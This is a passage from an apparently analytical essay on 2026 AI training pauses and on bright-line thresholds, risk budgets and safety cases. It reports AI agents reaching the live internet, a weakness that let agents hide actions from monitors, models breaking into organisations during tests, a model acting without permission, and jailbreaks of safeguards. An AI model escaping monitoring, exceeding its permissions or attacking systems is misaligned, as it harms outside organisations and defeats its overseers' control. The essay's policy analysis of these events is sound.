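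Waiting was valuable here because OpenAI learned things in those 11 days that changed what it did next. If it had closed only the gap it knew about, its models would have kept training in an environment with several other gaps.

The decision to restart was the weaker part, because outsiders could not examine the grounds for it at the time. OpenAI published its reasons in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed. It said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or ones that the monitors would detect only after an agent had used them.

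A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

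### A release that OpenAI refused

While training was still paused, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for public release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

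This is the clearest case among the 2026 halts of a developer refusing to take one more step. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, and the new model's name suggests a modest update. Someone at the company could have argued that it was only slightly riskier than a model customers were already using, but any such argument did not prevent the halt.

GPT-6.1 Astra was also shelved for a reason that none of the thresholds described so far covers: it did things it had no permission to do. Those thresholds mostly concern what a model is able to do. A model could be below all the capability thresholds and still be unfit for release because it acts without permission, so a developer that relied on those thresholds alone might have released Astra.

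### Anthropic's break-ins and its tests

After reviewing about 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations while outside partners were testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The partners' test environments were not properly cut off from the internet. Qianlong reports that two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins until Anthropic told them.

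Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August. Qianlong adds that it also moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work. Stopping the evaluations removed the immediate danger, because the break-ins had happened during them. But developers also use evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, so a company that stops testing while it continues to train will know less about its next model than about its last one.

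Anthropic's longest delay that year was unrelated to these incidents. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held back a Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. This was a delay in release, which doesn't prevent a company from using the model internally or training its successor.

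### Why Anthropic delayed its next model

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November affected pretraining, the first stage in making a new model, which comes before reinforcement learning. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as explaining that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required better alignment and security than the company had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

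That weekend, rumours had circulated that Anthropic had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought they were overblown. The rumours are unlikely to explain the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, as Tech Trenches points out. The company also made that decision before it declared its research threshold met on 10 November, although it may have seen that coming.

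Anthropic used the time to move staff and improve its computer security. Nolan reports that dozens of technical employees had already switched to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and the company was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says the company will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

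Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a developer can change the risk it takes. He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In the terms used earlier, the developer partly controls p, and a delay is worthwhile if it lowers p enough. With V = 100 and g = 2 again, a delay that loses a tenth of the gain, or 0.2, is worthwhile if it lowers the step risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points, because 0.2% of 102 is about 0.2. If the next step carried a 1% risk, improvements made during the delay would have to remove about a fifth of it.

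He nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. But he thinks developers need to slow down, since AI is surpassing people in one field after another.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends this position with numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when anyone else does, then Anthropic stopping alone would lower the chance from 80% to 60%. This argument depends on Anthropic being much safer than its rivals, which every developer is inclined to believe about itself. It also leaves out options between racing and giving up. If Anthropic could delay for six weeks and still be ahead, it would keep its supposed advantage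 and also reduce the risk.

### Incidents did more than thresholds

OpenAI's two training halts and Anthropic's summer pause followed incidents in which models had escaped their limits. August was the only time a developer also gave a preset threshold as a reason. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic's November delay resulted from a standard the company had recently raised.

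Developers reacted to these warnings while the damage was still limited, which is encouraging. But if a model caused a catastrophe without any smaller failures first, developers would have no warning to react to. A threshold set in advance would be most useful in that situation. These halts also don't show how often developers stop when they should, because we rarely hear about the times a company considered stopping and carried on.

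Competitors had similar problems. KTVU's list of incidents includes a Meta model that hacked another company during testing and a Google model that broke into three companies in May. Meta disclosed its incident in August, and Google disclosed its own only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The halts at OpenAI and Anthropic came close together because the companies were having similar accidents, and there is little sign that either stopped because the other did.

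In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's agent reached the internet and before OpenAI announced its wider pause. On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its own delay, OpenAI published a statement saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asking every leading developer to make the same commitment. But Tech Trenches notes that the statement set no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement, so it didn't commit OpenAI to a matching delay.

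### Are the delays too short to matter?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up nearly half of it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, measures the delay by how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, published on 1 December, Lifland (2026) estimates a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining is delayed, so on this estimate it takes two to three weeks of delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by one day.

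This is a strong objection if the purpose of a delay is to give the world more time. It has less bearing on whether Anthropic can make its own next model safer. Thieves who would have stolen the weights in November may fail in January because security has improved, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. The delay is likely to achieve more if Anthropic moves more researchers from building models to making them safe.

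Outsiders would find it hard to check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see pretraining begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Tech Trenches still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

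The delay also had little visible effect on Anthropic's business. The company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Funds that track stock indexes had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it doesn't suggest that a short delay would be commercially disastrous either.

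Lifland wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. He and Amodei disagree partly about how long the safety work will take. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If it took only a year or two, a slowdown by American companies alone might be enough.

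Mowshowitz goes through Amodei's reasons one at a time in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published on 2 December. He says the worry about authoritarian states seems to be about a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to manage that danger. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei would still oppose it, his case against a pause has to rest on the benefits of AI and his belief that Anthropic can build it safely.

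Amodei promises that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, "we would stop". Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes it, or of why he expects to find out in time if he is wrong. A pause threshold is meant to address the second problem by specifying in advance what evidence would make the company stop.

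## Do bright lines stop the drift?

Specifying evidence in advance works only if people can later agree that the evidence has arrived. A bright line is a threshold stated so clearly that even people with opposed interests would agree whether someone has crossed it. In the late 1990s Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. One driver appealed against a ticket for doing 85 miles an hour, and the officer who stopped him could not say what speed would have been acceptable. The state's supreme court struck the rule down in 1998 as too vague, and Montana returned to numerical limits, with 75 on its interstates. A driver doing 80 there is clearly over the limit, even if he argues that he was driving safely.

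Like Montana's old rule, most pause thresholds don't set a number. If they did, a company could no longer excuse crossing one by saying that the new model barely differs from the last or that the wording might not cover it, but it could still change the number.

### Why people stop at a conspicuous line

Thomas Schelling, who described how salami tactics work, also had an explanation of where they stop. In *The Strategy of Conflict* he asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Neither choice has any merit except that each person expects the other to make it. Economists call such a choice a focal point.

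Schelling thought that enemies settle on limits in war in much the same way. Both sides understand "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. He said the same of nuclear weapons, although the physical gap between them and other weapons was small. In the 1960s the US Army deployed the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with the force of roughly 20 tons of TNT, which a few bombers could match with ordinary bombs. An officer could have argued that firing one would be only slightly worse than an air raid, and that firing a bigger one would be only slightly worse again. But no later stopping point is as obvious as zero, so both sides have a reason to stay at zero even when a small weapon would do little harm. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons as one would use a bullet, but no country has used one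 in war since 1945.

Deterrence helped too, and a nuclear explosion is hard to miss or deny. But a training run can go unnoticed outside the data centre, and a developer that exceeds its own limit doesn't expect retaliation.

A line that depends on a quantity is weaker. In August 2012 President Obama said his red line in Syria would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". By the following June his administration had concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin several times on a small scale, and it responded by promising more help to the rebels. In August 2013 an attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American count. The United States still didn't strike, and instead accepted a deal under which Syria gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. The threat therefore achieved something, but Syrian forces used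 sarin again in 2017.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether a known line helps a group to hold back. Groups of ten players contributed chips to a common pool, and everyone lost money if the total fell short of a threshold. When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, most groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed, even though they could announce pledges first. Uncertainty about how much they would lose did far less harm.

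AI developers are closer to the second group, because nobody knows where the danger begins. Agreeing on a number wouldn't put them in the first group. In the experiment, a group that missed a known threshold was certain to lose, but a developer that exceeds an agreed number may lose nothing unless somebody enforces it.

### One exception predicts the next

Schelling's argument concerns two parties watching each other. The psychiatrist George Ainslie applies similar reasoning to one person at different times. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that a personal rule works because each choice is evidence of how the person will choose later.

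Suppose Ostrey can release a model today for a gain of 60, or finish its safeguards and release it next month for a gain of 100. Its managers still divide a future gain by one plus the number of months until it arrives, so waiting is worth 50 to them and they release today. But suppose the same choice will come up with a new model every three months, and the managers believe that today's decision will set the pattern for this model and the next three. Releasing early each time is then worth 60 + 15 + 8.6 + 6, or about 89.6. Waiting each time is worth 50 + 20 + 12.5 + 9.1, or about 91.6, so they wait, even though they are as impatient as before.

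The rule is only as strong as that belief. If the managers can call today's release a special case, their decision about it predicts nothing about the next three, and they are back to comparing 60 with 50. Ainslie thinks this is why many drinkers find it easier to give up alcohol than to drink moderately. They can't deny having had a first drink, but they can always argue about whether the third was one too many.

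In a 2001 paper, Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested the idea by asking students to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, with money in one experiment and pizza in another. Students chose the larger reward more often when a single decision covered a whole series of weekly choices. Suggesting that today's choice might predict later ones also helped, but less. A board that reviews one model at a time is in the same weaker position as the students who chose one week at a time.

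Ainslie also describes drawbacks of personal rules. A single lapse does more damage when it breaks a rule, because the person takes it as proof that the rule has failed. And when a lot depends on a clean record, the person has a motive not to notice a lapse. A company with a bright line could likewise become worse at noticing that it has crossed it.

Legal scholars have studied the same process in courts and legislatures. In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), Frederick Schauer points out that people who make a slippery-slope argument concede that the first step is harmless but predict that later decision-makers will fail to distinguish it from a harmful one. That prediction needs evidence, because otherwise one could object to any first step, including one towards caution. Schauer thinks the danger is greatest where the boundary is vague, which is a reason to prefer bright lines.

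Eugene Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) lists ways one decision makes the next more likely. For example, the first decision may lower the cost of the second, or each change may be too small for anyone to bother resisting. One of his mechanisms works even when everybody votes sincerely and nobody changes their mind. Suppose three people on Ostrey's board must decide whether to keep the tenth model in the company, offer it to selected customers or release it to everyone.

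- The chair prefers selected customers, then keeping it in the company, then everyone.
- The finance director prefers everyone, then selected customers, then keeping it in the company.
- The safety director prefers keeping it in the company, then everyone, then selected customers, because she thinks a limited release would expose the model to thieves without revealing many of its flaws.

The board first votes two to one to offer the model to selected customers instead of keeping it in-house, and later votes two to one to extend the release to everyone. Yet the chair and the safety director would both have rejected a full release if the board had considered it at the start. A chair who foresees this should vote against the limited release, even though he would otherwise prefer it. If a firm rule prohibited wider release, he could safely vote for the limited one.

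### Does AI have any natural lines?

A line at zero is easy to see, but a developer that wants to stay in business needs one somewhere higher, and the abilities of AI models mostly improve gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expected many warning signs but argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no single event would make it clear to everyone that the time to act had come. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. A fire alarm is useful in such a room because it lets people leave without looking foolish, even if they had already smelled the smoke.

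*Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, a forum post from early 2026, claims that this has already happened. It reviews the red lines people used to propose and finds that models reach each one while experts are still arguing about what it means. Anthropic's threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, but the company says it focuses mainly on biological ones. OpenAI treated a model as High in both fields while saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model met the definition. People debating whether AI systems can copy themselves end up arguing about what counts as copying.

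The post's other main example is internet access. Some early proposals would have forbidden AI systems to act online on their own, and companies now sell systems that do. OpenAI's coding tool has an option, nicknamed "yolo", that turns off both user approval requests and the sandbox around the program. In February 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed more than a million credentials and the email addresses of more than 6,000 owners.

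The ban on acting online is the weaker example. Outsiders suggested it, and the post cites no developer that promised to observe it, so its disappearance is weak evidence about whether companies keep to lines they have adopted. The case about definitions is stronger, and the commenters supplied more evidence for it. One of them argued that AI advice adds little to the chemical danger, because a terrorist would still need controlled ingredients, costly equipment and laboratory skill. The author replied that the equipment costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and that models could probably guide a novice through the rest. They did not agree on whether the line mattered or whether a model had crossed it.

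Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines *Smokey* takes as a starting point, replied in the comments that he had asked how people could decide when to stop and had not tried to define any particular line. He argued that societies already have rules about what nobody may do, from the Ten Commandments to tax law, and that one murder doesn't make criminal law unnecessary. If there is a point beyond which nobody can control an AI system, he wrote, the harder it is to locate, the more urgent it is to draw a line well before it.

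The author answered that he favours enforced red lines, and that every line people draw and then ignore weakens the next. He fears that if dozens of people died in a chemical attack planned with AI, the public would see it as one more crossed line rather than an outrage. Schelling's reasoning supports him, since a focal point depends on what people expect, and people who see a line ignored become less confident that the next will hold.

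Von Wendt's most useful suggestion is to define a red line as something a person must not do, such as training with more than a certain amount of computing power or skipping a required test, rather than as an alarm that goes off when a model turns out to be dangerous. A developer can know what such a rule requires before anyone knows how capable the model is, whereas with an alarm the developer has to interpret a result when it would rather carry on.

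The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with the support of several Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. It also asked for strong enforcement, which both von Wendt and his critic consider missing.

### Karnofsky's case against binding lines

Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent the if-then commitments that companies adopted in 2023, later had doubts about them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but he thinks firm ones can be worse because the people who write them must predict years ahead what will be good for safety. His main critic in the discussion on LessWrong was Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum.

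Karnofsky uses the term "grey zone" for the range in which a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk of biological misuse was high. Karnofsky concludes that he was wrong to imagine a single line that would come early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to persuade governments to act.

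Habryka agrees that nobody has found clear triggers, but he argues that safety advocates should therefore stop asking for conditional promises and press for limits that apply immediately, such as caps on the computing power a company may use for training. Karnofsky's objection has less force against a line set where the developer can no longer show that risk is low. Anthropic used such a line for Opus 4 and acted on it. The objection is stronger if the line must also convince other people to stop, since they will ask for proof of danger.

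**Pressure on the risk assessment.** Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. Such pressure encourages the motivated misperception that Ainslie describes. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he expects honest risk reports to be easier to write when no drastic consequence follows from them.

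A commenter on *Smokey* found a possible example. In a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about Claude Opus 4.6, five first answered that the model could, or probably could, replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company went back to those five but not to the 11 who had said no. It may have had a good reason, such as a misunderstanding of the question, but checking only the unwelcome answers can only lower the number who said yes.

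Habryka complains that the promise that caused this pressure never really bound the company. He compares it to a website that promises not to share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. In his view, whether Anthropic would pause always depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea.

Anthropic's actions after dropping the promise give each of them some support. In November 2026 it declared, based on a forecast, that its research threshold had been met, which it might have resisted doing if a pause had followed. But in August, when no pause would have followed either, it told the public that the acceleration was less than a factor of two without saying how close its estimate was to two. Under both policies, the company also assesses itself, which adds to the pressure. Tech Policy Press points out that governments don't let makers of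 food or medicines be the sole judges of their products' safety, and argues that independent bodies should help set AI thresholds as well as check them.

Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with making its models much harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards), which took cooperation between many departments that had other priorities. He is less sure about its effect on security. The policy led the company to concentrate on protecting its models' weights, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave its servers, and he worries that it neglected ordinary precautions that would help against many kinds of attack. The policy's next level seemed to require protection from state-backed hackers, which he thought Anthropic could not achieve within about two years without something close to a pause. In his view, this left staff to choose between long shots and small improvements.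 He now favours ambitious but achievable targets, and compares this approach to a runner trying to beat her own record instead of the world record.

Habryka says he told Anthropic employees for years that they could not protect their models from state hackers, and that they dismissed him. He blames the company's judgment about what it could do, not the making of promises. The promise to protect the models also misled outsiders. When people told him it was important for American companies to beat China to powerful AI, he objected that China would steal the weights, and they cited Anthropic's commitment to prevent it.

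He also doubts the success with jailbreaks, and estimates that about ten hours' work is enough to get past any model's safeguards. Others in the discussion corrected him in part, pointing out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's protections at the time did not cover. Researchers later got past the biological filters too, but it took them about 40 hours, and Anthropic closed the gap after they reported it.

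These replies don't refute Karnofsky's practical point that a bright line determines what a company works on as well as when it stops, and that a line nobody can meet gives engineers little guidance. But if the danger is real, being unable to build a safeguard in time is a reason to stop, and the original policy provided for exactly that situation.

Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic paused alone, some companies close behind it would treat the pause as an opportunity. In the grey zone, he thinks, the pause would look like a false alarm and might help rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. He can imagine circumstances in which a company should stop alone, and has written a private document about them, but he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a commitment.

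Habryka replies that a promise to stop only if others stop is very different from an unconditional one, and that Anthropic could have written the conditional version from the start. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to his mast. Karnofsky published escape clauses of this kind in 2023, and Habryka acknowledges that he has been fairly consistent. Habryka's complaint is about what others at the company led the public to believe. He would also like to see the private document. A list of conditions that only its author has read can't work as a threshold, because nobody else can tell whether the conditions have been met.

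It took Karnofsky about a year, from February 2025 to February 2026, to get the policy changed. He offers this as proof that Anthropic could not revise it at will. So even a line that a company may legally change at any time can slow the company down, though Anthropic still changed this one after a year of internal argument.

### Comparing the candidates

A good line would be clear, easy to check and close to the danger, but these aims conflict. Schauer's later book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) uses the example of a restaurant that bans dogs so that they don't annoy customers. Anyone can apply the rule, but it keeps out a quiet guide dog and lets in a noisy parrot. The four lines below involve similar compromises.

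| Line | Example | Clarity | Ease of checking | Closeness to the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above 10²⁶ operations | High | Fairly easy, from chips and electricity use | Low, and falling as methods improve |
| Measured capability | No model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Low | Hard, and dependent on the tests | High |
| Banned activity | No live internet access during training | High if the wording is narrow | Easy for the company, hard for outsiders | Depends on the activity |
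| Perplexity | No model that scores below 0.7 | High if everyone uses the same text and units | Moderate, with access to the model | Moderate, but blind to later training |

A limit on training compute is a plain number, and California's law on frontier AI already uses 10²⁶ operations to decide which models it covers. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If they needed only a third as much each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that would have taken 27 times as many at the start, even though the limit hadn't changed. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it better tools or more time to reason, neither of which counts as training. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which put 98 statements to 166 experts and also consulted the public, found broad agreement that several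 kinds of institution should set thresholds and that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. Participants were divided over what role limits on training compute should play.

Most developers now base their thresholds on measured capability, which comes closest to what people fear. Anterola and colleagues found that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one, and they warn of a race to the bottom without a common minimum. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI's Critical threshold for models that speed up AI research. It argues that waiting for a fivefold acceleration that lasts several months would let about three years' worth of progress accumulate before the threshold was reached. The threshold also lacks a working definition of a generation of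 progress, and OpenAI had no outsider evaluate GPT-5.5 in this category.

The post proposes a halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This threshold is much clearer. But METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 20 times that. Somebody would have to develop tasks that can measure a two-month horizon before a model reached it.

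Banning an activity comes closest to Schelling's "no gas". OpenAI's September incident suggests how a ban can work. The agent was not supposed to reach the live internet at all, so when it did, the company could stop without debating whether the contact was significant. Under a limit on "excessive" internet use, that debate would have been likely. The weakness of bans is that the activities most worth banning are also the useful ones. Companies could earn very little from AI agents that never went online, so a complete ban on internet access would face constant pressure for exceptions. A ban that costs companies nothing would avoid that pressure but may not prevent much.

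### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a line of a different kind. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast amount of text. Developers can measure how well it does this on text they kept out of its training. If the model gives the true next token a probability q, its loss on that token is −ln q. Averaged over N tokens, the loss is

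L = −(1/N)(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N).

This average is the log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better predictions. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that lowering it drives most other progress in AI, and he published OpenAI's figures so that other developers could compare theirs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured these figures on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models that scored below 0.8 were sharply better at mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 they began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

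Pachocki expects more such jumps between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

The measure has advantages for dealing with the problem of small steps. It gives a fixed scale, so a developer can't hide its total progress by comparing each model only with the last. It can also be taken before the company trains the model to follow instructions or releases it. Finally, it shows how misleading a small increment can be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave the right token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76, and would be 50% at 0.69.

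Nobody knows what those last three points would bring, as Pachocki says. He names as a weakness that the score isn't tied to any particular ability, along with three others that Mint's *Explained* lists: developers use different test data, the measure misses improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low the score can go. As models approach that floor, smaller and smaller drops in the score may therefore accompany larger and larger leaps in ability.

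The omission of later training looks the most serious. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, though almost three years passed between them. OpenAI made nearly all of its progress in that time by other means, above all by training models to reason at length before answering. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted almost everything OpenAI released until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so the measure may be more informative now. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity.

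The problem of comparing companies looks easier to fix. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.69 and appears to be in Pachocki's danger range. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which would remove the difference. Microsoft also showed that companies can make comparisons by cooperating. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own model on OpenAI's data, divided the text the same way OpenAI does, and reported a loss of 0.819.

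Cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite and it passes any perplexity limit. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss a subtler one or be unable to say whether an unusual training method counted as cheating. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

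Larsen and colleagues worry more that, under a limit, researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them on a large model. If the limit were lifted, or one company broke it, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Anyone who stole the methods could use them immediately. Further training of today's pretrained models might also be enough to produce an AI researcher better than any human, which could then find its own way around the limit. For these reasons, Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would rather restrict AI research itself than the models it produces.

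Larsen and colleagues nevertheless judge that the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party applied it, because companies could start with a flawed standard and amend it. That third party doesn't exist yet. The proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Pachocki has so far proposed a scale for setting limits, but he didn't name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

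The milestone may be harder to agree on than the limit. A developer would know when it had reached 0.70, but it would then have to show that it could monitor the next model well enough, and "well enough" is as vague as anything in the present frameworks. Even so, a clear number would be better than a capability threshold, under which a company keeps training while its staff argue about whether the model has crossed it. If the company had to stop and test at a clear number, its staff would have the same argument while training was paused, and the pressure to settle it quickly would fall on the company.

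## Which other rules keep small steps from adding up?

A clear numerical threshold can make a company stop and test, but someone still has to decide how much risk is too much, what evidence is good enough and when work may resume. Several other rules address those decisions and make drift harder, but a company that wants to continue can gradually weaken each of them.

### A budget for the total

A risk budget caps the cumulative risk of a series of steps, counted from a fixed starting point. Each release uses up part of the budget, and the company must stop when the next one would exceed it, even if the new model is barely riskier than the last.

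Suppose Ostrey's board had set a budget of 2% before the company's first model. The first five models, with estimated step risks rising from 0.1% to 0.5%, would have used about 1.5%. The sixth, at 0.6%, would bring the total to 2.08%. Ostrey would have to stop after the fifth model, or find safeguards that cut the sixth model's risk to about 0.5%.

This is much stricter than the expected-value test, which would let Ostrey release 15 models if it starts with a value of 100 and gains 2 each time. A budget also counts dangers the company has already survived, which the test ignores. The best reason to accept these drawbacks is that the risk estimates may be wrong. The table gives each plan's expected value both if Ostrey's estimates are right and if the true risks are three times as high.

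| Rule | Models released | Estimates right | True risks three times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% budget | 5 | 108.4 | 105.1 |
| Expected-value test | 15 | 115.2 | 90.2 |

The budget leaves Ostrey 6.8 points worse off if the estimates are right and 14.9 points better off if the risks are larger. If those are the only two possibilities, the budget is the better rule whenever the chance of the larger risks is above about 31%.

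Aviation regulators set their limit for each catastrophic system failure in large aircraft by dividing up a total risk budget. They began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems. That gave a budget of one accident per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could be catastrophic, and allowed each an equal share, or one per billion flight hours.

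American nuclear regulators have guidance on small increases in risk. Since 1998 they have normally refused any change to a plant that adds more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of damage to the reactor core. They consider an increase between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 only if the plant's total risk is below 1 in 10,000, and they also look at the cumulative effect of earlier changes. The same small increase can be acceptable at one plant and not at another, which contradicts the one-more-step argument.

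The easiest way to get around a risk budget is to lower the estimates. Ostrey's risk team could fit the sixth model within the budget just by cutting its estimate from 0.6% to 0.5%, and no test could show that the new figure was wrong. If the team halved all its estimates, the company could release eight models within the budget, at a true cumulative risk of 3.5%. A company can also avoid a limit by classifying a hazard as less severe. Boeing assumed that pilots would react correctly to an unwanted activation of MCAS, so it didn't rate one as catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion limit did not apply. A company could also give itself a new budget every year, and three companies with budgets of 2% each would together allow a risk of 5.9%.

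### Making the developer prove its case

Another rule makes stopping the default. The company may take the next step only if it shows that the step is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against going ahead. The usual document for this is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. An operator there cannot start work until the regulator accepts its case.

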